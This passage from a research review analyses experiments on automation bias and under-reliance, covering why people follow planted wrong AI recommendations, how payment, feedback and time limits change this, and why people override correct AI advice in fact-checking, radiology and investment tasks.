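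Their remedy is a trial in which some people always have the system, some never do, some start using it at staggered times and others stop at staggered times. Comparing these groups gives all four effects without that bias, but each comparison uses only some of the participants. In their simulations of the first pattern, with β at 10 points, the staggered design estimated the gain from constant use more accurately only when the trial had more than about 830 people. With β at 20 points, the threshold was about 175, still roughly twice the 89 decision-makers in the median trial they reviewed. The method also assumes that the system stays the same, so it doesn't suit assistants that adapt to their users as the users adapt to them.

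## Why people follow wrong recommendations

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, about a fifth of the students who had watched an assistant fail four times in a row still gave up a correct answer when it disagreed with them. People may follow a wrong recommendation for any of three reasons: they can't tell that it is wrong, they could tell but don't check, or they check, reach a better answer and defer to the system anyway.

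Researchers can't tell from the follow rate alone why people follow a wrong recommendation. If people can't detect an error, paying them for accuracy should help little, while expertise should help a lot. If they could detect it but don't check, payment or an easier way of checking should help. If they check and then defer, they will abandon correct answers they have already given. The experiments provide some evidence for all three explanations, and the balance among them varies by task.

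### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could open a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

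Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, 121 worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those with the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. After opening it, they followed its recommendation 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, a discrimination gap of only 12.9 percentage points.

Like raw agreement, that figure doesn't separate participants who followed the chatbot from those who would have given the same wrong answer without it, because participants gave no answer before opening the chatbot and many people reach its wrong answers on their own.

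Participants chose whether to open the chatbot, so the follow rates describe only people who wanted help with a given puzzle. Participants who trusted AI more opened it more often, and those who enjoy effortful thinking opened it less often. The follow rates may therefore leave out some of the people best able to spot an error.

Comparing these results with the control group's avoids both problems. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, including puzzles for which they didn't open it. If the chatbot affected only the answers for which people opened it, the 25.2-point gain came entirely from the 54.4% of cases in which they did, so right advice raised accuracy by about 46 points in those cases. Under the same assumption, wrong advice lowered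 accuracy by about 27 points in the 52.8% of cases in which people saw it (14.3 divided by 0.528).

Participants who saw correct advice scored 92.7%, so without it they would have scored about 46%. Correct advice therefore fixed about 86% of the answers they would have got wrong (46 of 54 percentage points), and wrong advice led them to give wrong answers to about 58% of the questions they would have got right (27 of 46 points). The difference is 28 points, give or take about 16 for sampling error, so participants were probably better at telling correct advice from wrong than the raw follow rates suggest.

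Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their three experiments and a small extra sample (1,372 people in total), participants who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer from it followed that answer 73.2% of the time. They overrode it with the right answer 19.7% of the time and with a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

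But a final answer doesn't show how carefully someone checked it, and the 73.2% includes people who tried to check and failed. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test followed wrong answers less often, which suggests that some of those who did worse could not see the error. In the second experiment, scores on that test did not predict whether people followed the chatbot.

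The chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. Average confidence was 77% among participants with access to it and 65% among those without, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence was not reliably lower among participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it. In the first two experiments nobody learned which answers were right, so many participants would have had no reason to doubt themselves.

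### Questions on which the AI nearly always failed

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) also let people decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely describe in writing, because language models learn mostly from text. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

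In Study 1a (314 people), one of two groups could put each question to the live model. People without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so Study 1b (310 people) used recorded wrong answers. People who didn't see these answers declined 44% of the questions, and people who did declined 3%.

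The remaining three studies also varied payment. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything by declining. People chose whether to see the advice in Studies 2 and 3, while it appeared automatically in Study 4.

| Study | People (per condition) | Paid for accuracy | Declined: without AI, with AI | Correct: without AI, with AI |
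|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 812 (about 203) | no | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2 | | yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3 | 843 (about 211) | no | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3 | | yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4 | 853 (about 213) | no | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4 | | yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

Study 4 avoids the selection problem in the puzzle experiment because everyone in the AI groups saw the advice. Among unpaid participants, the share of questions answered wrongly rose from 38% to 92%. Much of that increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. They did not know the answer, so they could not detect the error from memory.

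The fall in correct answers needs a different explanation. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the AI and 7% with it, so the advice cost them about three quarters of the correct answers they would have given. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached. However, people would have been unsure of many of those answers. In Study 2, unpaid participants without the AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, compared with 76 for those with it.

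### When the evidence is one click away

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave people the evidence they needed to check an AI's advice. The 917 participants answered nine questions about news and sport in three rounds, and short videos on the same page contained all the answers. One group had only the videos. Two other groups also had an assistant built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. For one of these groups the assistant was helpful throughout, and for the other it was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third. Half of each group had videos of less than a minute and half had videos of one to five minutes, which made six conditions of about 150 people.

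In the third round, people with the deceptive assistant answered 45% of the short-video questions and 60% of the long-video questions without watching the part that contained the answer. They got about 20% of those right, which was 29 points (short videos) and 32 points (long videos) below people who had no assistant and had not watched that part either. Among people who did watch it, the gap was 9 points for short videos and 5 for long ones.

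Most people who watched the relevant passage could find the answer. In the group with long videos and no assistant, they were right 86% of the time. So people's inability to detect the error explains little of the lost accuracy in this experiment, most of which came from people who didn't check. Deferring to the assistant after checking can explain at most the 5 to 9 percentage points that watchers lost. Some of those watchers may have missed the relevant moment, because a passage counted as watched if they had played more than half of it.

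Participants chose whether to watch the passage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking. Careful people may have been more likely both to watch and to question an odd answer. A stronger design would require a randomly chosen group to watch the passage before answering.

Some participants did become suspicious. With short videos, 16% of people using the deceptive assistant asked it and then watched the relevant passage, compared with 8% of those using the helpful one. With long videos, the shares were 14% and 10%. The deceptive assistant also saved people no time on short videos, whereas the helpful one cut the time they needed in the third round by 15%. But people generally checked less as the rounds went on. Between the first and third rounds, the share of questions on which they consulted only the assistant rose by 15 to 17 percentage points. Confidence stayed around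 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, including among people who had accepted false answers without watching anything.

People may also accept errors they notice, or avoid looking closely for errors, because fixing them takes work. Beck and colleagues found evidence of this in their annotation experiment, where participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged.

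### Clinicians given faulty advice

A doctor reading a scan can see the evidence and is trained to interpret it, so wrong recommendations should be easier to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale for reporting how suspicious it looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the system would seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

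Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The difference therefore shrank with experience, from 60 percentage points to 37, which would fit the explanation that people follow wrong advice partly because they cannot see the error. Experience may also make people more willing to contradict a machine, and this comparison does not separate that effect from the effect of skill.

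These drops compare results with wrong suggestions to results with right ones, so they include both the harm from wrong suggestions and whatever the radiologists gained from right ones. The differences between experience levels are also imprecise, because each level had about nine radiologists if the groups were roughly equal.

Showing clinicians the reasons for a recommendation may not help them catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

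An experiment with pathology experts shows the third explanation most directly, because the experts gave their own answer before seeing the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise theirs. The researchers recorded whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate to the other side of 25% to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38.

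The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, because experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 cases. But the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the rate at which experts followed wrong advice that contradicted a correct judgment must be higher. Some of the 38 reversals may also have been small. An expert who first estimates 27% and then settles on 24% crosses the cutoff and counts as a reversal, but may have felt unsure from the start.

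### Do people defer to machines as such?

People who defer to AI advice after checking it may be giving it special authority. In an interactive experiment with real payments, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*) found that simply knowing an AI had generated the advice made participants rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment, harming themselves and third parties.

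*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with civil servants (1,345). Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

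These experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically defer to algorithms, especially because the largest sample consisted of officials, who would use such predictions at work. But the experiments don't show that people rely on algorithms appropriately, because people who follow an algorithm and an expert equally often may be following both too much.

The second experiment suggests that people judge advice partly by whether it fits what they already believe. Participants followed a prediction more often when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person it concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, had made the civil servants more alert to bias.

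Studies may disagree about the effect of labels partly because they use different human advisers. In the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to an average of other participants' guesses. Comparing the algorithm with a human expert would be a stricter test. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, mistaking a human adviser for an AI made little difference. Across these studies, an AI label sometimes increases reliance, but people also follow wrong advice from sources they believe are human.

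### Payment, feedback and time pressure

Paying participants helps to distinguish people who can't do better from people who don't try. In the film experiments, the advice was equally wrong for paid and unpaid participants, but payment raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. Payment also made people ask for advice less often. In Study 2, paid participants asked for it on 4.9 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In Study 3, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3.

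Study 4 gives the best estimate of how much payment reduced the harm from wrong advice, because people could not avoid the advice. The advice lowered accuracy by 20 points without payment and by 13 points with it. Payment therefore removed about a third of the loss, and that third must have come from people who were able to do better.

Participants could have looked up the answers elsewhere, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they did. But if payment had mainly led people to look up answers, it should also have raised accuracy among those without the AI. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 33% with payment in Study 2, but payment did not raise it in Studies 3 and 4. In those two studies, payment seems to have made people more willing to trust their own memory over the advice.

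The paid participants did badly under the rule that set their earnings. In Study 4, those without the AI would have lost an average of about 4 cents over the six questions, and those who saw its advice would have lost about 39 cents. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. Payment made people only slightly more willing to decline, with or without the AI. The researchers had expected AI advice to weaken this effect, but they found no reliable sign of that in any of the three studies.

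The largest improvement came when Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback. In their third experiment, 238 of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither. Among people who opened the chatbot, the combination reduced how often they followed wrong answers from 80.0% to 57.7% and increased how often they followed right ones from 87.6% to 92.2%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 8 points to 34.5.

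The participants with payment and feedback seem to have worked harder on the puzzles, and solving a puzzle is the surest way to notice that the chatbot's answer is wrong. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, 64.2% of them were right, compared with 42.4% of the others. Greater suspicion of the chatbot would also have made them follow its right answers less often, which did not happen.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback, because participants received either both or neither. Feedback could have taught people that the obvious answer was often wrong, but it could not have helped them predict which of the chatbot's answers would be wrong, since its accuracy was random from one puzzle to the next. The film experiments, which used payment alone, suggest that payment caused at least part of the difference.

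Payment had no detectable effect in the first speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, perhaps because effort helps little in that task. A profile contains only weak clues about whether someone will want a second date, so a person who studies it for longer may still not know when the model is wrong. In other tasks, such as solving a puzzle or recalling a half-remembered film, effort can sometimes lead to the answer. This difference could also explain why the studies reviewed by Kaur and colleagues have conflicting results on whether payment matters, though nobody has tested this by varying both payment and how much effort helps.

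In two experiments, a time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often. It should have if people follow wrong advice because they don't think it through. In the second experiment by Shaw and Nave, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked. Those who opened the chatbot followed wrong answers in 72.3% of cases with the limit and 74.6% without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts gave up correct judgments in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure.

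Time limits did harm in other ways. Pathologists who reversed a correct judgment ended up further from the truth when they were rushed. When the chatbot was wrong, people with 30 seconds overrode it and found the right answer only about 6% of the time, roughly 12 percentage points less often than people with no time limit. Much of that drop came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but couldn't find the correct one under pressure, rather than from people deferring to the chatbot. People with no time limit already followed about three quarters of its wrong answers, which also left limited room for time pressure to increase deference.

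### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

When an AI system is more accurate than the people using it, and they can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong, they will get the most answers right by following all of them. Researchers who plant errors in the recommendations therefore risk presenting a sensible habit as a failure, especially if they also choose hard questions and make the errors plausible.

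Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants could not have been justified in delegating to the AI, because its advice was almost always wrong. But the participants did not know that, and they had reason to expect an AI to know about films. When the researchers put the questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Under the payment rule, a participant who believed the AI was right more than half the time would expect to earn more by answering than by saying "I don't know". The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses to the same extent.

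The puzzle experiment shows how far apart reactions to errors and overall harm can be. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51% across right and wrong advice, compared with 46% for people working alone. Using the estimates above, someone who opened the chatbot scored about 93% when it was right and 19% when it was wrong. At those rates, a chatbot that is right a of the time gives an accuracy of

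0.93a + 0.19(1 − a)

With the chatbot, these people would score higher than the 46% they would have reached alone, as long as it is right more than about 37% of the time. At 90% accuracy they would score about 85%. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot with a different record, then even a strong tendency to follow its errors could leave them better off when they are poor at the task. The benefit disappeared in the third experiment for participants who received payment and feedback. They scored 63% with the chatbot available and 64% on the puzzle without it.

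The video experiment is open to a similar objection. The assistant had answered two rounds of questions correctly before it began to deceive people. When it was helpful, people who skipped the relevant part of the video were only 5 to 8 points less accurate than people who watched it. Participants may not have thought this small gain was worth several minutes of watching, particularly as they earned nothing extra for being right. Møller and colleagues describe their result as the effect of help followed by failure, not as a general reaction to a deceptive assistant.

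The objection does not apply to some designs, because participants have good evidence that the system is poor. Some people still followed the speed-dating model that had done little better than a coin toss, and some students still followed the always-wrong assistant after feedback. But reliance was much lower than in the film and puzzle experiments, which suggests that a reasonable expectation of accuracy explains much of the reliance found there.

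Experiments that randomise payment, such as the film experiments, address a different part of the objection. They show that some people already knew enough to avoid the errors, but not that these people were wrong to save themselves the effort when nothing depended on the answer.

The other way to avoid the objection is to study a system's own mistakes at their natural rate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses both with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, or 2.3%. Accuracy fell after assistance in 32 diagnoses, but it improved in more. The researchers attributed 12 of the 32 losses to a pathologist adopting the system's error.

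These 12 cases are a tenth of the system's mistakes, a far lower rate than in the experiments with planted errors. The difference may partly reflect expertise and partly how the researchers counted. The puzzle and film experiments used errors designed to be plausible or hard to check. The trial could record this kind of harm only when the pathologist's own diagnosis was correct. If the system tends to fail on cases that pathologists also get wrong, the figure understates how often they accept its errors.

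There is even less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot gathered information from patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot and could not reliably tell them apart. This makes it unlikely that doctors copied the chatbot's output wholesale, but the trial did not examine what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

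Natural errors are hard to study in accurate systems because there are few of them. The lung trial included more than 5,000 assisted diagnoses but had only 120 mistakes to examine. If these were independent, the true share that led to this kind of harm could be from about 6% to 17%. The range would be wider if several pathologists saw the same mistake. Researchers could narrow it without inventing errors by collecting a system's real mistakes and showing them more often than they would normally occur, as long as they told participants how often the system would be wrong.

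## Why people override correct recommendations

When an AI system is more accurate than the person using it, overriding it usually makes the person's decisions less accurate. People override such systems often enough that they tend to do worse with the AI than it would have done alone. They may overestimate their own judgement or underestimate the system's. Both errors can lead to the same decision, so researchers need special methods to tell them apart.

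### What overriding costs

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. Some experiments scored accuracy and others scored errors or quality, so the researchers expressed every difference in standard deviations.

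People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever had done better alone, the people or the AI (95% range 0.07 to 0.39).

This average combines two opposite results. In experiments where people were better than the AI, using it improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, people using it scored 0.74 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

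That shortfall of 0.54 is evidence of underreliance. On questions with two options, people can score below the AI only if they reject more right recommendations than wrong ones, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

This reasoning applies to much of the data, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems and about 85% of the comparisons came from tasks with a fixed set of options. It is weaker for questions with three or more options, where someone can reject one wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

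The formula for final accuracy, h + r(a − h), gives a rough estimate of how often people followed the better systems. If they followed right and wrong recommendations equally often, their follow rate (r) equals the share of the gap between their own accuracy (h) and the AI's (a) that they closed. They gained 0.74 and fell 0.54 short, so they closed about 58% of the gap (0.74 ÷ 1.28), when they should have closed all of it. The figure is approximate because the two averages aren't on exactly the same scale. It is consistent with the first speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, where no group's average follow rate exceeded 60%.

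People who are better than the AI have to be selective about following its recommendations to gain anything from them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that being good at a task also makes people good at judging when to trust their own answer. They cite an experiment from their data set that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When judging whether hotel reviews were real or fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, more than either achieved alone.

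These scores fit the suggestion. If people made errors independently of the AI and always chose between their own answer and its recommendation, they needed a discrimination gap of at least 65 percentage points in the cases where only one side was right to reach 90% on the birds. Under the same assumptions, the gap on the hotel reviews was at most 43 points and could have been zero. People may therefore override good recommendations about fake reviews partly because they can't tell which of their own answers are weak.

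The pooled figures compare performance against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This standard is slightly too strict, because luck can decide which one looks better. If 40 people working alone were exactly as good as the AI, chance would raise the standard by about 0.06 standard deviations on average. The bias shrinks as the difference between the people and the AI grows, so it explains little of the 0.54. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and, as Berger and colleagues pointed out, few experiments gave participants feedback.

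More capable systems have not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People using AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people using AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with a range of 0.18 to 0.52. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

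Overriding at the same rate also loses more accuracy when the AI is better. If people can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, their accuracy falls below the AI's by (1 − r)(a − h), where r is the rate at which they follow it, a is its accuracy and h is their accuracy without it. At a follow rate of 58%, they lose about 4 percentage points when the AI is 10 points more accurate than they are, and nearly 13 when it is 30 points more accurate.

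### Too much faith in one's own evidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) studied why people underuse a system whose accuracy they know. In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement, they saw a probability that it was true, generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true, and they explained this to participants.

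Participants could search the web before using a slider to give their own probability that a statement was true. A probability above 50% counted as an answer of "true". They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning another $20. They saw the right answer after every statement.

Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have scored higher by following it.

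In a second stage in September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. In one arrangement they had no AI, and in another they saw one of only three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%), each an average for a group of statements. Comparing these two arrangements gives a rough estimate of how often people followed the AI, again assuming that they followed right and wrong recommendations equally often.

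| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI right | People alone right | People with AI right | Implied follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | about 64% | about 0% |
| 81% | 81% | 74% | 78% | 57% |

People were right to disregard the AI when it was unsure, because their own judgement was better. When it was confident, they should have followed it every time, and they lost about three percentage points by not doing so. The implied follow rates are imprecise, and rounding alone could move the last one by 14 points either way. Still, people clearly responded to the AI's confidence, though less than they should have.

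These scores can't show why people override correct recommendations. Someone who sees that the AI rates a statement 90% likely to be true and still answers "false" may doubt the AI or be too sure of something they found online. Agarwal and colleagues call the first error AI neglect and the second overconfidence. To tell the two apart, the researchers needed to know how good people's own evidence was.

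The researchers estimated the strength of people's own evidence from the participants who had no AI. If statements that people rated 90% likely were true only 75% of the time, for example, then the evidence behind a 90% rating was worth 75%. They also used how long people spent and whether they looked anything up to estimate what evidence the participants with AI would have had. They then matched the two groups by rank, assuming that a person whose evidence for a statement was stronger than 70% of other people's would give a higher answer than 70% of them after seeing the same AI probability. This let them estimate how people combined their own evidence with the AI's.

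The correct combination follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, that the AI puts a statement at 90% (odds of 9 to 1), and that a person's own evidence puts it at 20% (odds of 1 to 4). If the two sources are independent, the odds multiply to 9 to 4, or 69%, and the person should answer "true". A general version lets people give each source too much or too little weight:

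log-odds of the answer = b × log-odds from the AI + c × log-odds from own evidence

In this example, b (the weight on the AI) and c (the weight on the person's own evidence) should both be 1. A b below 1 means AI neglect, and a c above 1 means overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation and found a b of 0.8 and a c of 1.6. These weights would put the person in the example at 39%, so they would wrongly override the AI. Correcting only c would bring them to 59%, enough to follow the AI, while correcting only b would leave them just below 50%.

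Across the whole experiment, the researchers estimate that removing overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, removing AI neglect would raise it by 0.1, and combining the evidence perfectly would raise it by 2.2. The participants' most extreme answers also suggest overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they rated certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated certainly true were false.

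The split between the two errors is less certain than the accuracy scores. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule. If some people copied the AI and others ignored it, the estimated rule would describe neither group. The analysis also assumes that time, searches and reported use of other sources capture every way the AI changed people's own research.

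Overconfidence would still fit the results of other experiments, including Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment and He and Buijsman's study of loan predictions.

The fact-checkers stayed overconfident even though they saw the right answer after every statement. Feedback had a large effect in the conversations run by Jones and colleagues, where participants had no other way to learn how good the assistant was. The fact-checkers already had a reliable probability for each statement, so they mainly had to learn how accurate their own judgments were. That may be harder, because people can dismiss each mistake as specific to one statement.

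### Less effort without enough reliance

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated certain to be true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. In the second stage, access to the AI's probabilities reduced reported use of outside sources from 69% to 63% of statements, and average time from 48 to 45 seconds.

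This could have reduced accuracy by leaving people with poorer evidence of their own, but the effect was small. Across all statements, the estimated chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points. It fell by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated below 25%, but these were rare.

When the AI was confident, many participants did less research but still overrode its answer. Doing less research would have made sense if they had then accepted the answer. Response times are therefore a poor measure of reliance, because a quick decision can be either a hasty rejection or an unquestioning acceptance.

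Agarwal and colleagues also projected how accurate the same people would be with a better AI. They assumed that people would react to a given probability from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, exactly as they had reacted to the same probability from GPT-4o. On a sample of 5,000 statements, GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time, and people using it would have been right 74.1% of the time. Sol with web access was right 86.4% of the time, but people using it would have been right only 83.0% of the time. The AI's accuracy rose by 13.1 percentage points, but the accuracy of people using it would rise by only 8.9, about a third less.

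That projection depends on people treating the two models alike. They might give more weight to a newer model, or become warier of one that so often expresses certainty. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) hired 180 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. The radiologists looked at chest X-rays from past patients, estimated the probability of various conditions and recommended whether to treat or follow up. The AI was an image-recognition system trained on more than 250,000 X-rays.

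The researchers randomised whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities with the X-ray, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This made four conditions. In one version of the experiment, each radiologist worked under all four in random order, with different patients in each. In another, they read the same patients' X-rays under all four, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. This let the researchers compare how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI.

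Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

In an experiment with radiologists, the AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of the participants, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved clearly towards the AI's. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. They also improved accuracy for patients about whom the radiologists were unsure, but reduced it where the radiologists were already certain. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy.

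An average effect of zero is not surprising in itself, because the AI and a typical radiologist were similarly accurate. But the radiologists could have become more accurate by combining the AI's reading with clinical information that it lacked. If they had combined the two correctly, the extra information would never have made them less accurate on average. Because they made errors, they missed this improvement and also lost accuracy on the cases where the AI's reading was misleading.

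In the model that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour, one of the two errors is giving the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. In the later fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues give the radiologists' weights as 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own evidence. A person with these weights would put the statement in the earlier example at 35%, close to the fact-checkers' 39% but for a different reason. Correcting the weight on the AI would raise the 35% to 73%, while correcting the weight on the person's own evidence would lower it slightly.

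Comparing the weight of 0.26 with 1 overstates the error, because even an ideal radiologist would give the AI a weight below 1. The AI's prediction is based on the same image the radiologist reads, so it partly repeats evidence the radiologist has already used. The researchers accounted for this overlap and still found that the radiologists underweighted the AI.

The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's reading as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist and the AI each put the chance of disease at 70%. If their readings were independent, and disease and no disease were equally likely to begin with, the two together would justify about 84%. If both readings rest entirely on the same faint shadow, the right figure is still 70%, because raising it would count the same evidence twice.

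Double counting could explain how AI predictions make radiologists less accurate. The researchers show mathematically that underweighting the AI, on its own, can only reduce the benefit of seeing its predictions, so some other mistake must cause the harm. The same person can therefore override the AI too often in some cases and give it too much influence in others.

The fact-checkers mainly overrated themselves, whereas the radiologists judged their own evidence about right and undervalued the AI's. The fact-checking paper suggests that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overestimate themselves. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the experiments also differed in the task, the type of AI and the method of estimating people's own evidence, since only the radiologists judged the same case twice. A fairer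 comparison would give novices and professionals the same cases and the same AI.

Distrust of outside advice could also help explain why very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If so, they should also have rejected some correct suggestions. They were slightly more accurate than the beginners when the suggestion was correct, but they may have needed its help less.

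### Preferring human advice but following the AI's

In experiments on investment decisions, people expressed a dislike of AI advice but did not give it less weight than a person's. Kappes and colleagues, at City St George's, University of London, recruited more than 1,250 people for a series of these experiments. According to a Ukrainian news report, Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a person or an AI. They then made an investment decision, received advice from one or the other at random, and could change their decision. They could win or lose real money.

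Most participants said they disliked AI and preferred a human adviser, yet human and AI advice changed their decisions by about the same amount. Random assignment matters because, if people had chosen their own adviser, the group receiving AI advice would have consisted mostly of people who liked it.

In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, in three experiments with money at stake. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often, but most chose the human when they could pick an adviser.

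In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) also varied whether the advice was right. Participants chose between two index funds. One was always the better deal, but the fees made this hard to see. Participants decided alone or with advice from a chatbot, a chatbot presented as belonging to a bank, or a human who earned money for persuading them. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports 3,700 participants, which would be about 530 in each of the seven conditions if they were equal in size.

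The share of people who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when the chatbot recommended it and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot recommended the worse one. Human advisers had significantly less influence. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants knew it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice.

Bad advice may have had a larger effect because there were more people whose choice it could change, even if people were no more willing to accept it. If 60% of people would have chosen the better fund without help, good advice could change the choices of only the other 40%, while bad advice could change the choices of the 60%. An effect of 20 points for good advice and 30 for bad would then mean that half of the people who could be persuaded were persuaded in each case.

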